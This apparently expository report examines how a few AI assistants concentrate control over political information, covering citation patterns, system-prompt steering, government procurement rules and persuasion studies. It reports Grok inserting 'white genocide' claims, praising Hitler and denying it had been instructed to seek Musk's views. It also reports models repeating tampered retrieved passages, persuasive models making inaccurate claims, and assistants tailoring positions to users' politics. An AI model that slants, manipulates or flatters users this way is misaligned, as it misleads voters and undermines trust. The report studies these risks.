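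Many people read AI answers without opening an assistant. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 60% said they read AI summaries in search results, while 49% used chatbots. Since Google handles about nine-tenths of web searches, the most widely read AI answers probably come mostly from one company.

ChatGPT has also become a large search service. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. An OpenAI product lead said it receives about a fifth as many search-like questions as Google, though he did not say which Google figure he was using. In the European Union, ChatGPT search averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, and the European Commission now classes it as a very large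 online search engine.

News is still a small part of what people use assistants for. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people get news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults in the United States were using chatbots for information about the elections. But a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, so an assistant can affect how much people trust a newspaper they read elsewhere.

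Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American users of chatbot apps regularly used just one in the second quarter of 2026, while 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Regular use meant opening an app at least five times in a month. In an earlier Apptopia figure, reported by Fortune (2026), one user in five used several apps, but that included anyone who had opened a second app even once. Both figures leave out websites and AI overviews, so they understate how often people see a second AI answer. Even so, when two assistants disagree about hospital waiting times, most users will probably not find out.

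### How many models write the answers

Three American companies, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, train the strongest models available to the public. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind. There are fewer leading models than assistants, because some assistants use another company's model. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so someone who checks ChatGPT's answer against Copilot's may be comparing answers from closely related models.

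Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so researchers look at the questions that both get wrong. If a multiple-choice question has three wrong options, none more tempting than another, and the models err independently, they should pick the same wrong one about a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement on wrong answers in two large collections of test results, and more accurate models agreed more. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed any link between the models. An outsider counting independent models may therefore count some twice.

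*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while between human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for the effective number of sources, three equally accurate models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such models could never raise the number above 1.3. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

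Some of this correlation comes from the task itself. Two forecasters who separately give an event a 60% chance will miss by the same amount whether or not it happens. That applies to people too, so it does not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer ones are more accurate, but they may not be more independent if accurate models tend to share more of their remaining errors.

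*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller test on difficult science questions, in which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it if asked again, so these were not random slips. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but it suggests that a confident answer from a second company's assistant is weaker confirmation than it seems.

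Many political questions have no settled answer, and for these the concern is the range of views that models mention. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, review research on this, including a study by Wright and colleagues in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than basic web searches did. Post-training is the cause most consistently identified in the research they review. They note that some narrowing is welcome, since post-training also removes false and abusive text. If post-training is the main cause, companies could make their assistants' answers more varied without collecting new data, but each would need a reason to do so.

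### Which sources assistants cite

In January 2026 a British think tank, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), published an analysis of how four AI tools answered questions about the news. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular news source. City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources* adds that the BBC appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI overviews and 36% of answers from Perplexity, an AI search company. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers and the *Telegraph* in 4%.

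Contracts and lawsuits probably explain these differences more than editorial judgement does. Some publishers, including the *Guardian*, have licensing agreements with AI companies, while others try to block them. The BBC threatened to sue Perplexity over the use of its reporting. *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) notes that Perplexity still cited the BBC often, even though the BBC blocks the company's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The owner's name is also a poor guide to which sources a product uses. Google owns both Gemini and AI Overviews, yet one never cited the BBC and the other cited it in half its answers.

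Tobitt also reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations to journalism went to a single news brand. Carragher measured this kind of concentration across countries, using counts of how often five AI systems cited news sites. In the median country, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as visits to the same sites. Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because an answer has room for only a few sources.

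The AI systems' rankings of news outlets were also more alike than the outlets' popularity would explain. Each system's ranking had a correlation of about 0.51 with popularity. If popularity were the only thing the systems had in common, the correlation between two systems' rankings would be about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51), but it was 0.65. A country's most visited outlet was also the one AI systems cited most in only 21 of 76 countries.

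Carragher then estimated that the concentration of news by owner would rise by 33.3% if all American web searches went through AI overviews and readers' attention followed the citations. Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised the same measure by 9.9%. The 33.3% figure is speculative because readers click on few of the links that AI answers cite.

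When users asked AI assistants questions in their own country's language, 16.7% of the citations to that country's news outlets went to state-controlled ones, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. A government that dominates what is online in its own language may therefore influence assistants it does not own, through the sources they cite.

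### Why different sources lead to similar answers

Two assistants asked the same question usually cite different pages. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June. In 85% of the comparisons between two engines, they cited none of the same pages. On the ten questions that all four answered with citations, the four together cited 2.43 times as many pages as the engine that cited the most. The test was narrow, since every question was about software for tracking a company's visibility in AI search. Tannenbaum's own company also monitors such citations. A study of 11,500 queries, which he cites, also found little overlap between the sources of Google's ordinary results, its AI overviews and Gemini.

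This is compatible with Carragher's finding that AI systems rank news outlets similarly. Two engines can favour the same outlets across thousands of questions but rarely choose the same article for any one question.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, compared the answers as well as the sources. They translated 500 real English search queries into Chinese and collected the AI overviews that appeared on Google and on Baidu, China's leading search engine. For the Chinese queries, the two engines shared only 103 of 3,183 source websites. Google's Chinese and English overviews shared 179 of 5,341. Yet software that compares the meaning of texts gave the answers a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.81, depending on which two sets of overviews were compared, where 1 means it detected no difference.

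Baidu's sources were also far more concentrated. One website supplied 27.1% of its source listings, compared with 6.6% for the leading site in Google's Chinese overviews. Several of the sites Baidu used most were its own, including its encyclopedia and question-and-answer service. Because Li and colleagues counted these sites separately, their figures understate how much material came from a single company.

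Several things could explain why engines with such different sources give similar answers. Many sites repeat the same facts, so four engines can cite four newspapers that all reprinted the health ministry's press release. Each engine has its own index of the web, its own way of turning a question into search queries and its own agreements with publishers, and these affect which copy it finds. The models that write the answers have also learned from much the same text, and may give similar answers even without the retrieved pages.

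The measurement exaggerates the agreement too, because texts about the same subject tend to score as similar even when they differ on an important detail. An answer that quoted the surgeon whose waiting list had grown might score close to one that left her out. Li and colleagues also compared sources across whole sets of queries, so their results do not show that the engines used different sources for a particular question and still gave similar answers.

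Which copy an engine cites can determine whether anyone visits a publisher's site, but the choice matters much less to a reader if all the copies trace back to one press release.

### Measuring the power of an assistant

Market shares do not show how much an owner could influence voters. In figures Eli Noam published in 2009, the concentration index for American television stations was only 253, which regulators would consider very low, yet many voters got most of their news from a few television companies. In *Media Power*, Prat (2018) therefore based an index of media power on attention share rather than sales.

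The simplest version can be worked out in a few steps. Suppose an organization has attention share a, and each voter remembers one report from one of their sources, chosen at random. Its owner wants the weaker candidate to win and slants every report accordingly. Then:

1. A fraction a of voters remember a slanted report, believe it and vote for the weaker candidate.
2. The others vote as they would have anyway. If a fraction q of all voters would have chosen the better candidate, that candidate now gets (1 − a) × q of the vote.
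3. The better candidate loses if this is less than one half, which means that q is less than 1/(2(1 − a)).
4. The lead that candidate would have had is 2q − 1, so the owner can overturn any lead smaller than a/(1 − a).

In a 2015 draft of *Media Power*, Prat calculated that News Corp, then the ultimate owner of Fox television and the *Wall Street Journal*, could overturn a lead of up to 22 percentage points, which implies an attention share of about 18%. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that the owner cares only about the election, that voters can't detect the slant, and that nobody switches to another source. When Prat instead treated 91% of voters as immune to manipulation, based on estimates of how much Fox News had changed votes, News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

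This example uses invented figures to show how the index would work for an assistant. Out of every 100 voters, 20 get all their news from one assistant, 30 use it alongside two newspapers, and 50 don't use it. Its attention share is 0.20 + 0.30/3, or 0.30, so its provider could overturn a lead of up to 43 points. If only one voter in five is naive enough to believe a slanted answer, the share falls to 0.06 and the limit to about 6 points.

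Now suppose the 30 people who also use newspapers read them only through the assistant's summaries. They may still think they have three sources, but the assistant's output determines what they learn from all three. Its attention share is then 0.50, and with one naive voter in five the limit rises to about 11 points. Surveys that ask people to name their sources could easily miss this. An organization can rank highly on the index without reporting news. When Prat and Kennedy applied the index across countries, Facebook was among the three most powerful outlets in 14 of them, according to Columbia Business School.

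Actual use in 2026 implies much less power. If the 10% of people who get news from chatbots each week all used the same one, and each had three other sources, that chatbot's attention share would be 2.5%. Even if everyone were naive, its provider could overturn a lead of at most about 2.6 points. That could still decide a close election, but it is far below the figure for News Corp.

### Whether competition disperses control

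There is a good case that this market is competitive. ChatGPT's share of the audience fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 46.4% in May 2026. Claude's audience grew from 60 million monthly users to 245 million in the last five months of that period. The main assistants have free versions, and the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen steeply. A user unhappy with one assistant can open another in a minute. A provider that slanted its answers clumsily would risk losing users, and its rivals would be keen to publicize the slant.

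But users do not switch apps as readily as this suggests. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Apptopia examined four pairings in which users of one app downloaded a rival, and in three of them the users then spent more time in the old app than before. In the fourth, people who already used ChatGPT installed Claude, and their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5% during the following 30 days.

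Google also builds Gemini into its search engine, its browser and Android phones, where people come across it without choosing it, and a competitor would not overcome that advantage with a better model. New companies face high costs for the enormous computing power needed to train a frontier model and for the web index needed to answer questions about current events. A European Union decision in July 2026 may help with the index, since it lets some chatbots with search functions apply for access to Google's search data.

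Competing assistants could also give much the same answers. Companies compete to make their models accurate, and more accurate models have more of their errors in common. Apptopia says most people use one app because the models are very similar and rivals quickly copy any improvement. This competition can lower prices and improve quality even if it gives users hardly any second opinion. It still makes a coordinated slant harder, because separate companies would have to agree on it or come under the same pressure.

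Open-weight models disperse control more directly. Whoever runs a copy writes the system prompt, chooses where the model searches and can train it further. The original developer cannot change or withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded, so no single decision alters what all the model's users are told. A university or newspaper could run its own assistant without anyone's permission. For republicans, this option matters even if few use it, because a realistic alternative makes users less dependent on the large providers.

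However, the original developer's post-training remains in every copy unless somebody trains it out. If a thousand organizations build assistants on one open-weight model, those assistants will share many of its mistakes and omissions. The strongest of these models need expensive computers. Smaller ones run on a laptop but store less information, and anyone running a model at home still needs someone else's search engine to find today's news. Most people are also unlikely to make the effort to run their own model, just as many of the students in Chen and Yang's experiment never used the free software they received.

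## Who can steer an assistant's answers, and how far users follow

People who do not run their own model depend on choices others make at several control points. A provider that wanted its assistant to stop mentioning the surgeon whose waiting list had grown could leave such reports out of the training data, train the model to prefer official figures, add a line to the system prompt, or change which pages the assistant retrieves. These methods differ in who can use them, how quickly they work and how easily others would notice.

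| Control point | Who holds it | How fast a change reaches users | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, and owners of data it buys or licenses | Months, with a new model | Very little |
| Post-training | The developer | Weeks or months, with a new version | Published principles, and changes in the answers |
| System prompt | The developer, and any company that builds a product on the model | Minutes | Usually nothing, though some companies publish theirs |
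| Retrieval | The provider, and any search engine it relies on | Hours or days | Which pages it cites, but not why |
| Content deals | The provider and the publisher | Depends on the contract | Often that a deal exists, seldom its terms |

### Changes that nobody intends as political

Many of the changes at these points have no political purpose. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how ordinary product decisions can change what assistants tell people without anyone outside the company being able to find out why.

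One of their examples concerns training data. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for the internal records of the failed American carrier Spirit Airlines. The records include about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. The sale was not yet final, and nobody outside Google knows how it would use the records. But a working company is unlikely to sell its staff's emails, so what models learn about how businesses operate may come disproportionately from businesses that collapsed.

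Retrieval can change much faster. The discussion site Reddit supplied 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations until early August 2026, according to the analytics company Promptwatch. Its share began to fall on August 8, the day ChatGPT changed how it turns questions into search queries, and was down 86% by mid-month. Outside analysts spent weeks investigating an earlier drop, in September 2025. One explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. If so, a technical change at Google altered which sources a rival's assistant cited.

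Reddit has licensing deals with both OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth $60 million to $70 million each, but a contract does not guarantee a publisher a prominent place in an assistant's answers. Assistants may also keep citing a source that has stopped correcting its errors. Other companies' assistants were still citing Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's software writes, although it had apparently not updated an article since April 24 and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting.

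Klonick and DiResta stress that none of these cases involved a malicious person. The same obscurity would protect someone with a political aim, because users could not tell whether a newspaper was dropped deliberately or because of a routine change to the search software.

Post-training involves more explicit judgements. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that somebody must decide which political questions have a right answer and how to treat the rest. Developers may then add filters that block a question or alter an answer. An outsider who notices a slant usually cannot tell which of these steps produced it.

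Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, found that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them. Providers have legitimate reasons for this, since a published prompt can help people get around safety rules. But it also means that when a new prompt changes an assistant's answers overnight, users may think the model or the facts have changed.

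### Grok in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote the instructions for its assistant Grok repeatedly in 2025, often in public. On May 14, according to a company statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), somebody made an unauthorized change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours Grok brought up a supposed genocide of white South Africans in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI undid the change and promised to publish its system prompts, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported.

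Other changes followed complaints from Musk himself. In June he objected to an answer about right-wing violence and promised to fix it. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted the instruction on July 9 and added a similar one within a week. On another occasion Musk disliked Grok's answer that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilization, and said he would fix it by morning. The answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his preoccupations, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

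The New York Times tested the effect by asking Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) notes that by July 11 more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. This shows that a few sentences of instruction steer answers imprecisely. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that a version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. This is good evidence that the prompt, rather than the training, caused much of the slant.

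xAI later named the lines it held responsible for the antisemitic posts, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it repeated the hatred in users' own messages. Another told it not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the prompt history xAI had published. Voluntary disclosure is therefore only as good as the company's record-keeping.

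Some of Grok's deference to Musk seems to have been accidental. When users asked for its opinion about a controversy, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. xAI's explanation, also reproduced by Willison, was that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's. In tests by the news agency AFP, reported in Space Daily, this happened only on certain questions, and Grok's responses denied that it had been instructed to do it. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. The company was still working on a fix to the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

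Users caught most of this quickly because it was so crude. An instruction to give official statistics more weight than interviews would embarrass nobody, and the surgeon would stop appearing in answers. Outsiders can still look for such a shift by asking many related questions before and after an update and comparing the answers statistically. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tried this approach using Grok 4's real system prompt. Such an audit can show that answers changed, but not who changed them or why.

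An audit can also miss a change if all its questions come from the same kind of user. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants, in which the user first revealed in passing a randomly chosen political identity. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservative ones, even though the average position hardly changed between the two versions.

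### Governments as regulators and customers

China regulates what assistants may tell the public. *Information Access of the Oppressed* describes a 2024 technical document from a national standards committee that forbids models to produce content violating the country's "core socialist values". The document requires companies to assemble at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and to check that it refuses at least 95% of them. DeepSeek's assistant declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings or Taiwanese independence.

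Because the rule covers every provider, a user in China who compares five assistants is likely to find that none of them will discuss these subjects. Competition between the companies therefore does not disperse control over them. Open-weight models let people partly avoid this control, at least abroad. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to answer the forbidden questions.

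Chatbots from companies outside China also vary their refusals with the audience. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian, but only 19% of those asked in English.

The United States government has used its power as a customer to influence how AI models answer. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, says the order is meant to ensure that models the government buys are reliable and free from harmful ideological bias. The models must answer factual questions truthfully and not slant their answers towards an ideology. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates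 for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

Those principles are hard to object to as written, and a buyer is entitled to specify what it wants. But the order's examples of bias, which include critical race theory and the idea of systemic racism, come from one side of American politics. *Information Access of the Oppressed* treats the order as an attempt to make companies conform to the administration's views, and discusses it alongside China's rules and Musk's changes to Grok. The American order is much weaker than China's rules, because it does not cover the versions that companies sell to the public and a company can decline the contract.

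Later rules have softened the wording but kept much of the government's power. In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, issued a contract clause that mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and asks for reasonable efforts to be accurate and to admit uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time, as FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that some people who had commented on earlier drafts welcomed the clause but worried about how it would work in practice. New Pentagon guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements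 for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

It is uncertain how much any of this changes. Hickok (2026) criticizes the December 2025 memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves, which suggests that a company could comply without altering much. A company could also keep a separate version for the government. But it may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies its largest customer, and the public would then use a model that reflects the government's preferences too. The government would have captured the company through a contract rather than a bribe, and if the contract were valuable, it could do so cheaply.

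### When someone alters the evidence

Someone who cannot touch the model or its instructions may still be able to influence what it retrieves. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. They gave each model a passage setting out the party's position, sometimes after tampering with it. They then scored the answers for accuracy to the passage, neutrality, and confidence that matched the evidence. The German scores, averaged over the three models, were:

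| What the models received | Score |
|---|---|
| The genuine passage | 97% |
| The genuine passage among irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| An opposing party's position, presented as this party's | Within 1 point of 97% |
| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| Two passages that contradict each other | 80% |

The test scored answers on how faithfully they reported the passage, so the high score for a substituted position means the models tended to repeat false information. Fidelity to sources is desirable, but it also lets whoever controls retrieval steer the answers, apparently to the point of getting a model to attribute the wrong policy to a party, in a neutral tone and with a citation.

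When passages contradicted each other in the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever came first instead of reporting the conflict. The order of search results could therefore decide the answer, though this pattern did not recur in the Dutch test. When the passage was missing, GPT declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually reported that the evidence was missing, but sometimes answered from memory anyway. Claude's answers from memory matched the party's real position 93% of the time, so a model's own knowledge can partly protect against bad retrieval.

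All three models also toned down the parties' language, most noticeably for the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. This finding is less reliable because other models did the scoring, and their scores differed from one another more on tone than on anything else.

### How far people follow

Steering an assistant's answers matters only if users believe them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. The researchers told a model to argue for one side of a political issue, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. Participants who talked to GPT-4o kept between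 36% and 42% of the shift a month later.

Post-training and prompting made more difference than the size of the model or what it knew about the person:

- Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size, with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points.
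- Giving it personal information about the participant added 0.4 points.

The most effective ways to make a model persuasive are thus ones that a provider already controls, but they are not exclusive to large companies. The researchers made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o by generating many replies and choosing the one that a second model predicted would persuade best. A small group could do the same, but it would still have to find people willing to talk to its model.

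Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. Telling the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combination of methods, which moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. Lying does not seem to explain the added persuasion, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The inaccuracies may arise because a model that has to produce twenty supporting claims in nine minutes runs out of true ones.

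*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign ads. In two experiments, 19,145 Americans gave their views on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, a campaign video lasting up to a minute raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, so some of their advantage may come from the extra time people spent on the subject. Among the newer models in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, 11.8.

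Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no general benefit from telling models to use facts. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. An instruction that works on one model may therefore fail on another. None of the companies' safeguards substantially hindered persuasion. In the second experiment, only one conversation included a refusal to persuade.

An assistant can influence people without openly arguing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which conversations with politically biased models moved people's opinions and budget choices towards the model's side, even among people who supported the other party. Recognizing the bias did little to prevent this.

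In their own study, Wise and colleagues had chatbots present the same facts about US defence spending with an emphasis on different values. This changed how much participants wanted to spend. But a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases. The study had 336 participants and covered a single issue, so it is much weaker evidence than the larger studies. But it suggests that a provider with users across the political spectrum would meet resistance from some of them if it pushed them all in the same direction. An assistant with information about its users' politics could avoid this by varying the emphasis.

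Paid participants differ from ordinary users in ways that could make these figures too high or too low. They agreed to discuss an issue the researchers chose with a model that had a single task, and they heard no reply from opponents, as they would in a real campaign. Few people seek out such a conversation. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that in 169,137 exchanges with Grok on the social network X, 76.8% of users prompted it only once and 1.46% did so five times or more. On the other hand, someone who consults an assistant every day for years, about health, tax and much else, may trust it far more than a paid participant trusts the model in an experiment. A nine-minute experiment cannot measure how small slants add up over those years. The experiments show that models can change people's minds when they engage with them, but not how many votes a slanted assistant would move.

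### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised not to steer users politically. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, tells ChatGPT to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum, give balanced information on contested questions and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also asks Claude to avoid manipulation and to help people reason well and reach their own conclusions.

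OpenAI and Anthropic test their assistants for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI grades answers to about 500 questions worded with five different slants, while Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposite sides and compares the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*.

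These tests vary the question rather than the person asking it. Timoneda's experiment varied the person, and GPT agreed with users on abortion whichever side they were on. Claude stated a position to 35% of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, though it did not tend to agree with them. An assistant can therefore look balanced in its maker's tests while treating users differently. The promises also mostly describe default behaviour. Anthropic generally lets businesses that build on Claude change its defaults on political topics, and the models in the persuasion experiments argued for whichever side the researchers chose.

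Whether a sincere, well-kept promise is enough depends on what liberty requires. If non-domination is only security against interference, the promise matters a good deal, because journalists can check answers against a published rule.

A republican would answer that the company wrote the promise, interprets it, measures its own compliance and can amend it. Timoneda writes that whoever controls an assistant's political behaviour can change it without notice, and that its political content is "subject to no external check". Even users who are treated fairly still depend on the company's goodwill. The promise may also lapse once the people who made it are gone. A new owner would inherit every control in the table, as the Nazis inherited German radio.

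On the republican view, a promise protects users only once someone other than the company can enforce it. A law could require providers to publish system prompts automatically, announce changes in advance and let independent auditors test unreleased versions. Neumann and colleagues found that most of the 109 users they surveyed wanted to see the prompts. But an official who can punish bias must also be able to define it, and critics of the American order fear that part of it most. Several auditors answering to different bodies, with appeal to a court, would be harder for a government to capture than a single agency.

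## How reliance on a few assistants could narrow knowledge over time

Even an assistant that nobody steers could change what a society knows, if later assistants learn from its answers. The feedback loop has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model on what people have written.
2. People ask the assistant instead of reading several sources, and put some of its answers into their own articles, reports and essays.
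3. Developers collect that writing and train new models on it.
4. The new assistants mention common points slightly more often and rare ones less, and people repeat those answers in turn.

Suppose hospital waiting lists are long for three real reasons. Of the articles on the subject, 60% blame a shortage of surgeons, 30% a shortage of beds and 10% poor scheduling. An assistant gives one reason per answer and favours the common ones, choosing each in proportion to the square of its share. It therefore blames scheduling in 0.01/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 2.2%, of its answers. In each round, half of the new articles repeat the assistant. The other half either repeat the previous round's articles or come from reporters who visit hospitals and find the three reasons in their original proportions. The share of articles that blame scheduling then changes as follows:

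| Round | Other half repeat earlier articles | Other half come from reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.2% |

Every answer in this example is true. The reporters stop the decline at about half the original level, but the assistant then gives scheduling as the cause in only about one answer in 230, so people who rely on it alone will hardly ever hear of the problem.

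An assistant that matched the articles' proportions exactly could still lose rare views by chance. If one article in a hundred makes a point, about 37% of random samples of a hundred articles will miss it. Copying cannot restore a point that has disappeared from the training text.

The loop can also run through web search, without any retraining. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from real web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added them to the pages the models read next. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations, a model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, for example, a model gave varied lists at first, but after five rounds each streamer appeared in all ten answers or in none. Druck and Smith did not simulate people publishing new articles in the meantime, and many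 of their questions were about the best product or place, so the result may not carry over to political news.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. In the paper's simulation, 25 people could pay for a sample from the full range of knowledge, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. A bell-shaped curve represented knowledge, with unusual ideas at its edges. The AI samples left out over 40% of the curve, everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle.

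Peterson's model measures how far public knowledge is from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half the price. The loss kept growing only if each generation mistook the knowledge it inherited for the whole range. It was smaller if people quickly noticed that unusual knowledge had become valuable, and minimal if the AI omitted only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the mean. The result therefore depends heavily on how much assistants actually leave out.

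Other researchers have run the loop on small but real models. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then trained each new version on text from the one before. After twelve rounds, the training text contained only 20% as many of the book's rarer words as it had at the start. The figure was 49% when 10% of each round's text came directly from the book, and 75% when 30% did.

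When language models are retrained on their own output, several models can deteriorate less than one. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then repeatedly retrained them on their pooled output. A single model performed best for the first few rounds, but four performed best over ten rounds, and diversity still helped when 10% of the text was fresh. These models differed because each was trained on separate text. Today's leading assistants are trained on much the same text, so having several of them may give less protection against this decline.

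*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in which people learn from each other and from an AI system that averages their beliefs. In this model, replacing several specialized systems with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic. If the global system also updates very quickly, it mostly learns from beliefs it has already shaped.

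In autumn 2026 a study of chatbots led to news reports of a "vicious cycle". *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026) linked the cycle to a possible global knowledge collapse. The study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), did not test a cycle. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 wordings, split the answers into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated how many equally common claims would give the same variety. The average was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, and 3,110 for the top pages of a Google search. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but by these averages it is about 16% less varied, and 18.7% is how much more varied Google is than GPT-5.

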